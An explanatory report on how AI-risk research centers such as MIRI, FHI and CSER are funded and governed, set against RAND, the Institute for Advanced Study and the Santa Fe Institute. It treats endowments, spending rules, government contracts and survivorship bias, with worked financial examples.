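# Independent research institutes as precedents for AI-risk centers

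## AI-risk centers and the older institutes they can be compared with

An AI-risk center is a research organization that mainly studies large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, either by itself or together with other dangers to humanity. The oldest dates from 2000, and five more of the best known opened between 2005 and 2016. Sandberg (2024), a member of one center, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that many of its topics drew sneers at first. AI companies and government agencies now work on the same topics, but several of the centers have closed, shrunk or left the universities that housed them.

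RAND, the Institute for Advanced Study and the Santa Fe Institute are private American research institutes between 42 and 96 years old. RAND has relied on long government contracts, the Institute for Advanced Study on invested capital, and the Santa Fe Institute on a small staff, many outside affiliates and several funders. They are natural precedents for anyone who wants an AI-risk center to last, though lessons drawn from three successes can mislead.

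### The early centers

| Center | Founded | Legal home | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | Its own nonprofit, in Berkeley, California | No single one; Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors among the largest |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005, closed 2024 | University of Oxford | Oxford Martin School, later Open Philanthropy |
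| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | University of Cambridge | Jaan Tallinn at the start, later a mix of trusts and foundations |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Its own nonprofit | Vitalik Buterin |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) | 2016 | University of Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | 2016 | University of California, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy |

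Four of the six centers have, or had, a host institution, which is a university or other body that legally employs a center's staff and holds its money. UC Berkeley, for example, hosts CHAI. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), the grantmaker recommended giving the university $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. MIRI and FLI are independent institutes, meaning each is a legal entity with its own board, bank account and power to hire.

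The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI as a three-year project with money from James Martin, given through what is now the Oxford Martin School. By Sandberg's figures, the School supplied 60 percent of FHI's funds between 2005 and 2016, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied 20 percent each. Open Philanthropy then made grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI had three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years and about 40 staff just before the pandemic.

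CSER studies existential risk, which the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* describes as a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species". According to CSER (2021), the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, met in the back of a Copenhagen taxi and founded the center with the cosmologist Martin Rees. They announced it before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. CSER credits Tallinn with the seed money. In *Fundraising Success*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes reported a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching gifts, for 2019 to 2024, and thanked ten backers by name. Its neighbor CFI started much more simply, with one £10 million grant, which the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into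 impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the year before CFI opened. Both centers now belong to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, a larger body that Cambridge launched in November 2023.

The same few donors fund several of the centers. Tallinn provided seed funding for CSER, has given money to FLI, and has served on FLI's board since the beginning. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists twelve contributors of at least $500,000, including Tallinn, Buterin and Open Philanthropy. FLI in turn made grants to researchers at FHI and to Russell. The six centers are therefore not six independent cases, and several could be hurt at once if one donor changed their mind or one market had a bad year.

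### Terms for money and control

Core funding is money that an institute may spend on its mission as it chooses. Price uses the term in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* for the £10 million that the Leverhulme Trust granted CFI for ten years. Project funding is tied to one named project. FHI's first major project, a European Union study of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008, was funded this way, and Sandberg recalls that FHI did less relevant research in those years "just to pay the bills".

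An endowment is invested capital that an institute means to keep, spending only a small share each year, often 4 to 5 percent. Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a large unconditional gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2021, and part of it serves as an endowment. FLI's *Finances* reports spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. FLI did little fundraising that year and covered the gap from "funds functioning as an endowment", which are funds that a board treats as an endowment but remains free to spend. That freedom matters because sustaining this level of spending indefinitely at 4 to 5 percent a year would require a fund of roughly $0.9 to $1.2 billion.

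A reserve is savings that the board may spend freely, usually measured in months or years of budget. MIRI (2025) aims to hold two years' worth. With a projected budget of $8 million, its target was $16 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, so it sought to raise the remaining $6 million. It raised $3.4 million, including a matching grant. Then, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Largely because of these two gifts, MIRI went from worrying about how long its money would last to holding more than three years of spending.

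A board of trustees (or directors) has final legal authority over an institute, including its money and the choice of its head. The donors behind the Institute for Advanced Study actively helped plan it, but they set up a board of trustees and a director to supervise it, according to the encyclopedia entry *Institute for Advanced Study*. A center inside a university usually has no board with this authority. It may have advisers, but the university decides on its jobs and accounts.

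### Three older institutes

Project RAND, short for "research and development", started at Douglas Aircraft in Santa Monica, California, right after the Second World War, to connect military planning to research. On May 14, 1948, it separated from Douglas and became an independent nonprofit. RAND still quotes its articles of incorporation, under which its work was to be "all for the public welfare and security of the United States of America". The US Air Force was its only client at first, but RAND has since worked for thousands. It has studied subjects ranging from the basing of nuclear bombers to health insurance and teenage smoking. It has eight offices in the United States, Europe and Australia, with about 150 people in its European branch alone. RAND also runs a graduate school and four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a US legal form that gives a private institute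 a long-term relationship with a sponsoring agency.

The Institute for Advanced Study, in Princeton, New Jersey, has no clients and charges no tuition. Louis Bamberger and his sister, Caroline Bamberger Fuld, established it in 1930 with $5 million, and the educational reformer Abraham Flexner became its first director. Its purpose is curiosity-driven basic research. According to its *Mission & History*, gifts and endowment income leave its permanent Faculty and its visitors, whom it calls Members, free to choose what they study. Albert Einstein, Kurt Gödel and John von Neumann were early Faculty members. Visiting scholars outnumbered permanent Faculty by more than ten to one in both 2019–20 (272 to 26) and 2022–23 (281 to 24).

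The Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, the youngest of the three, was founded in 1984, according to the Exploratorium's *Santa Fe Institute* (1996). It studies complex adaptive systems, whose many parts respond to one another and change as they do so, such as cells, economies and societies. Its founders wanted an alternative to the growing specialization of science. The institute is small by design and has no tenured posts. The Conversation's *Santa Fe Institute* describes a few resident faculty and postdoctoral researchers, along with visitors and a much larger external faculty. External faculty belong to the institute but have their main job, and so their salary, elsewhere.

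### What can last

"Lasting" is a slippery word for an institute, since the legal body, the mission, the staff and the ideas can each outlive the others.

MIRI has kept the same legal entity but reversed its mission. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders created it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI, where Yudkowsky still works, now argues that the only reasonable response to the danger of such AI is to stop AI development altogether until researchers know how to align these systems with human values.

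FHI, by contrast, has closed, but its ideas circulate widely and part of its staff stayed together as a team. Its AI governance group, by then the largest in the institute, left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI never planned to keep individual people. It hired on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates that only about 30 percent of those hired received an offer to stay on. Ideas have also spread well beyond the Santa Fe Institute, which counts dozens of centers around the world that study complex systems, many of them created by its current or former researchers.

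A long-lived legal body is therefore worth little by itself. Sandberg, who plainly regrets the end of FHI, still warns that organizations can lose their mission and become "self-perpetuating users of resources" that newer groups could put to better use. An endowment helps the legal body most, helps the mission less, and may not help the ideas at all. A donor who cares about the ideas might reasonably prefer a center that does good work for fifteen years and then disperses its staff to one that lasts fifty.

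### Four threats

A center can close or be badly weakened if its funding runs out, its host institution withdraws, its leader leaves, or people lose interest in its subject.

A center can lose funding when a grant reaches its scheduled end, when a market falls, or when a funder is unconvinced by its work. CFI opened in October 2016 on a ten-year grant. Five of MIRI's twelve largest contributors made their names or their money in cryptocurrency, and MIRI thinks a slump in that market may have held down its 2025 fundraiser. In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years. After outside academics and its own advisers reviewed MIRI's research, it decided on a single grant of $500,000 and warned that its support was unlikely to continue for long without a stronger case.

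A center with enough money can still lose the support of its host university. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later let the remaining contracts lapse, while a large part of the £13.3 million grant was still unspent. Independent institutes avoid this risk because they have no host, but they must do their own payroll, accounts and legal work, and they lack the standing that a university's name gives a young and odd-looking field. Open Philanthropy funded work at Berkeley partly in the hope of gaining that standing.

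Leaders matter most where a center has grown up around one person. Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI as Russell, and its case for CHAI rested partly on him. If a center loses such a person, it can also lose its funders' confidence. The Institute for Advanced Study is far past that stage, with nine past directors listed in a 2022–23 fact sheet, including J. Robert Oppenheimer.

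A subject loses its audience when funders, readers and recruits stop caring about the question or go elsewhere for answers. The second possibility is more awkward for AI-risk centers because it can result from their success. In its farewell notice, the Future of Humanity Institute was pleased that AI companies, government agencies and other nonprofits had taken up its topics, but these organizations also compete for the same researchers. A center that changes its subject similarly risks losing donors. When MIRI moved from technical research to public communication and policy, it did not know how many of its existing funders would keep supporting it.

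### The trouble with famous survivors

RAND, the Institute for Advanced Study and the Santa Fe Institute come to mind as models because they lasted. Drawing lessons only from organizations that lasted is survivorship bias, and it can mislead badly. Suppose a hundred institutes start on government contracts and ten survive, while ten others start with endowments and five survive. The endowed institutes survive five times as often, but someone who looks only at the fifteen survivors will find twice as many contract institutes as endowed ones and may conclude that contracts are safer.

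The bias also affects the record that survivors leave. RAND's history of itself lists, decade by decade, studies that changed something, from satellite design to the all-volunteer army. RAND acknowledges that the list is selective. But an institute with the same contracts and methods that folded after ten years would have nobody to compile such a list, and nobody would credit its habits with any results. The record also leaves out luck at the start. Few new centers can count on a gift of $5 million in 1930 dollars, or on the Air Force as a first client.

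The table of AI-risk centers has a milder form of the same fault. For some months CSER consisted of three well-known founders and an announcement. Any center that stopped at that point would have left almost no trace, so it would not be in the table. Long-lived institutes are still good evidence of how an arrangement works from day to day and where it causes problems. It is harder to tell whether they survived because of the arrangement, since that requires comparing them with institutes that had the same arrangement and closed.

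## The Institute for Advanced Study and life on an endowment

The Institute for Advanced Study pays about two thirds of its costs from its endowment, so a professor there can spend twenty years on one question without raising money for the work. This freedom is expensive. The founders gave a first installment of $5 million in 1930, and the Institute still raises tens of millions of dollars a year.

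### The gift and the plan

Louis Bamberger and his brother-in-law, Felix Fuld, ran a large department store in Newark, New Jersey. Fuld died in January 1929, and that September Bamberger and his sister Caroline, Fuld's widow, sold the business to R. H. Macy and Company, a few weeks before the stock market crashed. According to Stern's *A History of the Institute for Advanced Study 1930-1950*, which draws on letters, drafts and interviews, the siblings then wanted to endow a medical school in or near Newark. It would give preference to Jewish staff and students, because they believed existing schools discriminated against Jews. They asked their business adviser and a lawyer to look into the idea, and those inquiries repeatedly led to Abraham Flexner, who had investigated every medical school in the United States and Canada for a famous 1910 report.

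Flexner advised against a medical school in Newark because it would need a strong university around it and a hospital under its control, and Newark could offer neither. He expected New York's nearby medical schools to attract the best staff and students. He also thought that a school should choose people by professional standards alone. Then he asked his visitors whether they had ever dreamed a dream, and gave them a chapter of the book he was writing about what a modern university should be. He understood from them that their clients had some $30 million to give.

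Over the following months Flexner and the founders considered three plans. The first was to help an existing institution become a purely graduate university. Stern believes that Flexner had in mind Johns Hopkins, which needed about $10 million to give up most of its undergraduate teaching, but the founders wanted to benefit New Jersey. The second was to start a new graduate university there. When the founders returned from a vacation in April 1930, Flexner learned that they were not ready to pay for one. He then turned to a third, smaller plan, modeled on the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, which his brother directed and which took only people who already had doctorates. The lack of students, which now looks like a founding principle, was therefore partly a way to keep the plan within what the founders were ready to pay.

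The founders dropped several of their plans in those months, including the medical school and the preference for Jewish applicants. Flexner also talked them out of housing the institute on the family estate, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Carrie Bamberger Frank Fuld*. His design owes a lot to the founders being easier to persuade than most donors.

The founders of the Institute for Advanced Study set out several wishes about money in a June 1930 letter to the first trustees, which the institute printed in *Organization and Purpose* (1930). They expected to add to their initial sum from time to time. They hoped the trustees could find a site and buildings without using up capital, and they wanted no expansion into professional training unless separate funds would cover it. The trustees were never to accept a gift on condition that the institute change its fundamental aim. But the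 founders added that they did not want the letter to restrict the trustees' "complete freedom of action in years to come".

At the trustees' first meeting, that October, Flexner complained that poor pay drove American professors to write unnecessary textbooks and do other hack work. He proposed to hire a small number of scholars, pay them properly and leave them alone, and he asked the trustees not to hurry him. He took two years to announce his first appointments, the mathematician Oswald Veblen and Albert Einstein. By the 1933–34 academic year, the Institute for Advanced Study had five professors and more than twenty visitors. A center that starts on a three-year grant, as FHI did, cannot spend two of those years looking for the right people.

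The founders gave more money, as they had promised. The Institute was $3 million richer by the time it moved into its own building, Fuld Hall, in 1939, according to TIME's *Education*. The Institute for Advanced Study puts the brother and sister's gifts between 1930 and their deaths in 1944 at more than $16 million, so the famous $5 million was less than a third of the total. For its first fourteen years, the Institute had both an endowment and two living patrons on its board. Later donors added to the endowment, which had reached $400 million by 2005, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Simonyi donates $25 million to Institute* (2005). Charles Simonyi, a software developer and trustee, made his gift that year because he wanted the Institute to rely less on "uncertain" government funding.

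### How an endowment pays a budget

An endowment begins with a gift and the donor's conditions. Some donors require the institute to keep the original sum forever and spend only the earnings. Others specify a purpose, such as a professorship in physics. A board can also add unrestricted money, as at the Future of Life Institute.

The Institute for Advanced Study invests its endowment gifts together. Its endowment consists of about 140 funds, nearly all in one pool, according to its *Financial Statements and Report of Independent Certified Public Accountants* (2025). Each fund owns units of the pool, much as savers own shares in a mutual fund, and the Institute calculates the value of a unit every quarter.

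The spending rule is the formula or policy that fixes how much the institute may take out in a year. Drew Faust, then president of Harvard, explained the usual reasoning in *A letter from President Faust*. The university expected its investments to return 8 percent a year on average and prices to rise by 3 percent, so it aimed to spend about 5 percent. The remaining 3 percent stays in the fund because a professorship costs more every year. (The return after inflation is 1.08 ÷ 1.03 − 1, or 4.85 percent, so 5 percent is slightly too much.) Critics of rich universities have suggested spending 8 percent. On Faust's assumptions, an endowment would then keep its value in dollars, but after about 24 years those dollars would buy half as much.

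Markets do not return 8 percent every year, and an institute cannot adjust its staff each time the stock market moves. Many endowments therefore base their payout on an average of past values, often over three years. For example, a £75 million fund that pays out 4 percent might lose 30 percent of its value in a crash, then earn just enough to replace what the institute spends.

| Year | Value of fund | 4% of current value | 4% of three-year average |
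|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | £75 million | £3.0 million | £3.0 million |
| Crash | £52.5 million | £2.1 million | £2.7 million |
| One year later | £52.5 million | £2.1 million | £2.4 million |
| Two years later | £52.5 million | £2.1 million | £2.1 million |

The institute still has to make the cut, but the average gives it two years to do so, long enough to let contracts end and leave posts empty instead of dismissing people. The delay costs £0.9 million, which comes from a fund that has already shrunk. This is worthwhile if the market recovers quickly, but if it keeps falling, the institute will have to cut more deeply later.

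The Institute for Advanced Study's published policy has no such formula. Its trustees choose a percentage of the pool's market value each year. They can therefore respond sensibly to a crash, but no rule prevents them from spending too much in a good year.

The 2008 financial crisis tested the Institute for Advanced Study's reliance on its endowment. The director, Peter Goddard, wrote in the Institute's *Report for the Academic Year 2008–2009* (2010) that the endowment paid for 80 percent of core operating expenses. The investments had done less badly than those of many comparable institutions, but the Institute still had to work hard to cut spending. Its trustees pledged contributions that they expected to total $10 million a year for the next three years. The Institute got through partly because several very rich people sat on its board, and a new center that copied only the endowment would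 not have had their help.

Smaller swings are routine. The Institute for Advanced Study's net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) fell from $802 million to $780 million in the year to June 2016, while it drew $38.9 million for its operations. They rose from $829 million to $1,169 million in the year to June 2021, according to the institute's *Financial Statements* (2021). They stayed flat the following year, although donors gave about $35 million, according to its *Financial Statements* (2022). A board that had hired as if the 2021 gain were normal would have been in trouble within a year.

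### The accounts for 2025

In June 2025 the Institute for Advanced Study had net assets of $1.32 billion, up from $1.25 billion a year earlier. That figure includes buildings and subtracts debts. The endowment alone was worth $1.26 billion, and it changed over the year as follows:

| Endowment, July 2024 to June 2025 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Value at the start | 1,190.7 |
| Investment return | +88.0 |
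| New gifts | +46.0 |
| Taken out for operations | −61.9 |
| Value at the end | 1,262.7 |

The trustees had budgeted to spend 4.84 percent, but the actual rate was 5.12 percent. The $61.9 million covered about 67 percent of the $92.7 million in operating expenses. Without the new gifts, the endowment would have grown by only 2.2 percent, less than the 3 percent inflation that Faust assumed. On that assumption, the Institute was spending slightly more than its investments could support forever, even though they returned more than 7 percent that year, and donors made up the difference.

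The Institute used to spend its endowment much faster. The trustees set the annual spending rate at 6.7 percent in 2013 and 6.9 percent in 2014, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Financial Statements* (2014). One campaign tried to enlarge the endowment, largely so that the Institute could limit its yearly draw. Princeton Info's *Institute for Advanced Study Gets $100M* describes a $100 million grant from the Simons Foundation and a fund of Simonyi's, on condition that other donors match it within four years.

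Donors have restricted 63 percent of the net assets, or $835 million. The Institute for Advanced Study must use that money for the purposes they named, such as a particular school, and must keep some of the original gifts permanently. The unrestricted part of the endowment is $448 million, enough to cover nearly five years of operating expenses. That smaller amount is the better measure of how much financial trouble the Institute could survive and how freely it could move into a new subject.

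Even this money is not all easy to withdraw. Hedge funds hold 55 percent of the investments, and private partnerships, most of which run for ten years, hold another 30 percent. The Institute cannot withdraw from the partnerships at will, or from a third of its hedge fund holdings until their lock-up periods end. Together these make up almost half of its investments. It has also promised to pay another $123 million into the partnerships when their managers ask for it, which could happen in a bad year. To meet such demands, it has $188 million in cash and similar assets and can borrow up to $80 million from banks, though it borrowed none of that in 2024 or 2025. A small center would be unwise to copy this portfolio because it could not afford to keep so much cash in reserve.

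The Institute for Advanced Study raises money continually. Gifts and pledges came to nearly $68 million in the year to June 2025, according to its *Space for Discovery* (2026), and four donors provided 31 percent of that year's contributions revenue. Government grants brought in $5.3 million, equal to about 6 percent of operating expenses. The Institute's accounts treat these grants as gifts because the agencies receive nothing of equal value in return. Under a research contract, by contrast, the agency pays for work it wants.

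The more an institution relies on its endowment, the more its budget depends on forecasts of investment returns. Princeton University, the Institute's neighbor, draws 65 percent of its budget from its endowment. It has lowered its expected return and is preparing to cut spending, according to *A Cautionary Tale* by the investment manager TIFF. A lower forecast can require cuts even without investment losses. If an institute decides that it can safely spend 4 percent of its endowment each year instead of 5, it needs 25 percent more capital to support the same staff.

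### What permanence costs

The capital that an institute needs in order to last indefinitely follows from its spending rate:

capital = annual budget ÷ spending rate

At its budgeted spending rate of 4.84 percent, the Institute for Advanced Study would need an endowment of about $1.9 billion to cover its whole 2025 budget, 50 percent more than it has. At that rate, even the best-known endowed institute in the world needs other income.

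A center about the size of FHI before the pandemic would have forty staff. If each person cost £75,000 a year, including pension, taxes and office space, the staff would cost £3 million a year, and at a spending rate of 4 percent the center would need an endowment of £75 million. The £75,000 is an assumption, and a center that competes with AI companies for researchers would have to pay far more. FHI's largest grant, £13.3 million, would have produced £532,000 a year at 4 percent, enough for seven people.

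A center can also spend its capital until nothing is left. Call the capital E, the yearly spending S and the return after inflation r, and suppose that the center withdraws the money at the end of each year. After n years the balance is

E(1 + r)^n − S × ((1 + r)^n − 1) ÷ r

Setting this to zero and solving for n gives the life of the money in years:

n = −ln(1 − rE/S) ÷ ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If rE is at least as large as S, the return pays for everything, the formula has no solution and the money never runs out. For £13.3 million, £3 million a year and a return of 3 percent, rE/S is 0.133 and the answer is 4.8 years. Without any return the money would last 4.4 years, so investing it buys only about five months. Smaller teams gain much more.

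| Staff | Yearly cost | How long £13.3 million lasts at a 3% return |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | £3 million | 4.8 years |
| 20 | £1.5 million | 10.5 years |
| 10 | £750,000 | 25.7 years |
| 7 | £525,000 | 48 years |
| 5 | £375,000 | Indefinitely |

The table shows only 48 years of funding for the seven people whom the grant could support permanently at a 4 percent payout. A permanent 4 percent payout requires a 4 percent return after inflation, and the table assumes 3 percent. That one-point difference determines whether the institute is permanent, and it is well within the error of any forecast. An institute can avoid exhausting its fund by spending a percentage of the fund's current value each year, but its staff would then shrink slowly.

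A market crash would also affect the two centers differently. If the £75 million fund lost a fifth of its value and did not recover, it would support 32 people instead of 40. If the £13.3 million fund lost a fifth at the start, it could still support all 40, but for 3.8 years instead of 4.8. The center that plans to close can mostly avoid this risk by holding cash and short-term bonds, while the permanent center has to accept it because it needs higher returns.

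A permanent endowment also limits how much work an institute can do in its early years. The £75 million that would support forty people forever could instead support about 117 people for ten years, at the same 3 percent return. Donors who expect the most important decisions about advanced AI to fall within a decade therefore have little reason to fund an endowment. It makes more sense for those who think the problem will last for generations or doubt that anyone will fund it later. As a compromise, the institute could spend the money down slowly and let its trustees decide in ten years whether to raise more, but this only works if donors still care by then.

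### Does security dull research?

Flexner wanted scholars to have no duties that would distract them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had seen the Institute's professors while he was at Princeton in the 1940s, thought this was a terrible idea. *The Dignified Professor* (Feynman and Leighton, 1985) describes them as having "no classes to teach, with no obligations whatsoever", which left them with nothing else to do when ideas failed to come. Then, Feynman says, "a kind of guilt or depression worms inside of you", and still no ideas come. He blamed a lack of "real activity and challenge", since nobody at the Institute had to answer students' questions or deal with experimenters.

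Feynman argued that teaching helps researchers in two ways. During a dry spell, they can at least feel useful. Going over elementary material or hearing a naive question can also send them back to a problem they had given up on. He said he would never accept a job without teaching. The Institute cleverly met this condition by offering to share him with Princeton University, where he could teach half the time. He found it absurd that anyone should think so highly of him.

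Feynman's own story only half supports his argument. When the offer came, he was teaching at Cornell and was already burned out and unable to start any research. He recovered after deciding that he had no duty to meet other people's expectations and would play with physics for fun. He began with the wobble of a plate someone threw in the cafeteria, and this led back to the work that won him the Nobel Prize. Research for its own sake, with no concern for its importance, is very close to what Flexner was offering. But Feynman had the teaching job to fall back on while he played, and he credits it with keeping him going. He was also describing other people's misery from the outside, and he names no one. His argument is plausible as psychology but is weak evidence about how the Institute's professors fared.

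The best reply is that visiting Members heavily outnumber the professors, and most leave after a year or so, which constantly brings in new people and problems. The professors choose the Members and work closely with them. According to the Institute for Advanced Study, the Members in 2008–09 came from about a hundred universities and research institutions. The Institute's spending confirms that they are central to it. In 2025 its four schools spent $13.9 million on stipends and $14.7 million on salaries.

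A recent case shows how a young visitor can do what Feynman wanted students to do, by asking an awkward question about something older people had left alone. Gianmarco Caldini, a graduate student who visited in 2024, followed up a footnote in an old paper by the mathematicians Frederick Almgren and William Browder. They had promised a proof of a theorem, and nobody could find it. Caldini's landlady introduced him to her neighbor, who turned out to be Browder. With Browder and Camillo De Lellis, a professor at the Institute, Caldini found a new proof. The case is hardly typical, since it took some luck and the Institute tells the story in a publication for donors.

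Visitors answer only part of the objection. They bring questions but not laboratories, and professors who choose their own visitors may choose people who think as they do. Prizes also do not settle whether the Institute for Advanced Study helps its scholars' work. The Institute counts 46 of the 64 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, among its past and present professors and Members. An institute that invites the most promising mathematicians in the world would have a list like this even if it did nothing for their work.

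Feynman's complaint is also about lifetime posts without duties. An institute can protect its own finances with an endowment without offering such posts. An AI-risk center could hold permanent capital and still hire on contracts of two or three years, as FHI did, or ask its senior staff to teach. It would lose some candidates who want security, but it would avoid committing its income for thirty years to people whose subject may look quite different within five years.

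An endowed institute has no client who can complain and leave, so if the work goes stale, the trustees are the main people who can force a change. Flexner seems to have seen this at the start, when he told the first board that its job was not "to be merely amiable". Since the 1950s the Institute has reviewed its own direction about every ten years, and the review of 2008–09 took two years and covered all its academic work. The endowment did not prevent disputes over new schools and John von Neumann's computer.

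## RAND and the long government contract

RAND has always had clients who could complain and leave. In its first years it had one large client, the US Air Force, which paid for a broad program of research and let RAND choose most of the topics. RAND still earns most of its income from the federal government, but it now works for many agencies, which tend to order one study at a time.

### From Douglas Aircraft to a nonprofit

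As the Second World War ended, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the help of civilian scientists. Frank Collbohm, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, proposed that the company house a group of them to help plan future weapons. According to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, Project RAND began in December 1945 under a contract with Douglas and published its first report, on satellites, in May 1946. Collbohm ran RAND until 1967. *Early RAND* (Digby, 2001) collects former colleagues' memories of him and of those years.

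General Curtis LeMay knew that the Navy had ordered satellite studies from two contractors, and he gave RAND three weeks to write that report. RAND finished two days ahead of the Navy, according to RAND's anniversary volume *Project AIR FORCE* (1996).

RAND's position inside Douglas was awkward because the company sold aircraft to the same generals RAND advised on what to buy. Rival manufacturers had good reason to distrust RAND's advice, and Douglas had to worry that the Air Force would avoid buying its aircraft to avoid looking partial. In February 1948 the Air Force chief of staff approved separating RAND from Douglas. RAND became an independent nonprofit that May, and its contract moved from Douglas to the new corporation in November.

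The new corporation needed cash because contract clients usually pay after the work is done. The Ford Foundation lent it money interest-free and guaranteed a loan from a private bank. One account from Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, and InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* both put the two loans together at $1 million, but Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation* gives $1 million for Ford's loan alone. The smaller total is more likely because two of the three accounts support it, but those two may share a source, and neither divides the sum between Ford and the bank. Ford may have been easier to persuade than most foundations. In Columbia University's *Frank Stanton*, a former RAND chairman recalled that Rowan Gaither, who helped start RAND, later headed the foundation.

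RAND still has to pay its staff before its clients pay RAND. In September 2025, clients owed it $70.8 million for work it had already done, about two months of its contract and grant revenue, according to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*. A center that spends £3 million a year and relies on contracts with the same delay would need about £500,000 to cover its expenses until the first payment arrived. Few donors think of offering a loan for this purpose, though it costs them much less than an endowment and they may get the money back.

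A similar conflict of interest arose at another company in the 1950s. RAND's studies had helped persuade the Air Force to build intercontinental missiles, and several officials asked Collbohm whether RAND would oversee the engineering. He refused because he thought the job would change RAND too much. Ramo-Wooldridge took it instead. The firm's main backer made missile components, so critics suspected that the firm put its shareholders ahead of the government. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Nonprofits'*, a House committee said in 1959 that the firm's missile unit had to become a nonprofit to have a future with the Air Force. The unit preferred to stay for-profit, and the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation. An AI-risk center that advised governments while depending on money from an AI company would be in much the same position as Project RAND at Douglas.

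### A contract for a whole program

LeMay's office wrote Project RAND's statement of work in 1946. Under that statement, quoted in an early RAND paper, RAND would carry out "scientific study and research on the broad subject of air warfare" and recommend "preferred" methods and equipment. The founders also agreed that RAND would have ready access to Air Force decision-makers, stay outside the service's internal politics, and choose its own subjects as far as possible.

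The statement described a continuing program, so the Air Force renewed or changed the program as a whole. RAND did not have to sell each study separately and could pursue some that led nowhere. One of these, a long-running plan for floating military bases made of steel or concrete barges, never won enough support for a thorough evaluation.

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put new overseas bomber bases. Its planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch their bombers before a Soviet attack, so they wanted the locations best suited to an American first strike. RAND's team asked instead how the bombers could survive a Soviet first strike and then retaliate. It recommended protecting the bases and moving many bombers farther back, some of them to the United States, with tanker aircraft to refuel them in flight. Many officers disliked this recommendation, but the researchers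 pressed for it anyway. Under a contract for one narrow study, they might have had to answer only the original question.

RAND also earned a little money that it could spend freely. Many of its government contracts today are "cost plus fixed fee," meaning the agency pays what the work costs plus a fee agreed in advance. If a study expected to cost $1 million, with a $50,000 fee, ends up costing $1.1 million and the agency accepts the extra expense, RAND receives $1.15 million but still has only $50,000 left over. The fee can pay for work that no client has ordered, and early RAND used its contract earnings this way to support some private research. The government also helps pay for offices and administration, at rates it negotiates with RAND and later audits.

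RAND's freedom had clear limits. Collbohm wanted the Air Force to be RAND's only client so that it would trust RAND completely, and he expected staff not to discuss their findings outside Air Force circles. Ed Barlow, who joined in 1948, told Collbohm in 1960 that he was tired of Air Force problems and wanted to work on something more constructive. Collbohm said Barlow could, but there would be no money to pay him.

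The contract also did not make RAND's staff receptive to unusual ideas. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst who contributed to the anniversary volume, recalls that innovators often had to get past skeptical colleagues and nervous managers before they could argue with the Air Force. He credits RAND's reputation more to stubborn individuals than to its research environment. His account is fairly convincing because it is unusually frank for an anniversary volume.

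### The FFRDC form

The federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is the modern legal version of such a relationship. The 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, and the federal government provided 98.4 percent of it, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Most of that money goes to large laboratories, while RAND's four centers mainly produce studies.

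The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's rulebook for purchasing, requires the agency and the organization that will run the center to sign a sponsoring agreement, which states the center's purpose and how to close it in an orderly way. The agreement can last up to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five more at a time. Before each renewal, the agency must review whether it still needs the center, whether another source could do the work, and how well and how cheaply the center has performed.

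In return, the center gives up the right to compete with private firms for ordinary federal contracts. Its researchers may see secret government information and suppliers' private data, and a company would be foolish to share its data with a potential competitor. The rule protects the center's neutrality, but if the sponsor cuts back, the center cannot make up the loss by bidding for other federal work.

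RAND's *Contract Vehicles for the U.S. Federal Government* calls FFRDCs "long-term sole-source contracts", which the agency awards without inviting rival bids. Each contract has a ceiling, the most that the agency may order under it. The table's figures come from two contract databases, HigherGov and Federal Compass (*RAND FFRDC Research and Analysis Support*).

| RAND center | Main sponsor | Contract ceiling | Share of ceiling ordered |
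|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Research Institute, 2021 contract | Pentagon's central offices | $417 million | 85% |
| Project AIR FORCE, 2016 contract | Air Force | $265 million | 97% |
| Arroyo Center, 2021 contract | Army | $453 million | 32% |
| Homeland Security center | Department of Homeland Security | $495 million | 45% |

The Army and Homeland Security contracts are still running, so their shares will probably rise. The Army's contract lasts four years, with an option for five more.

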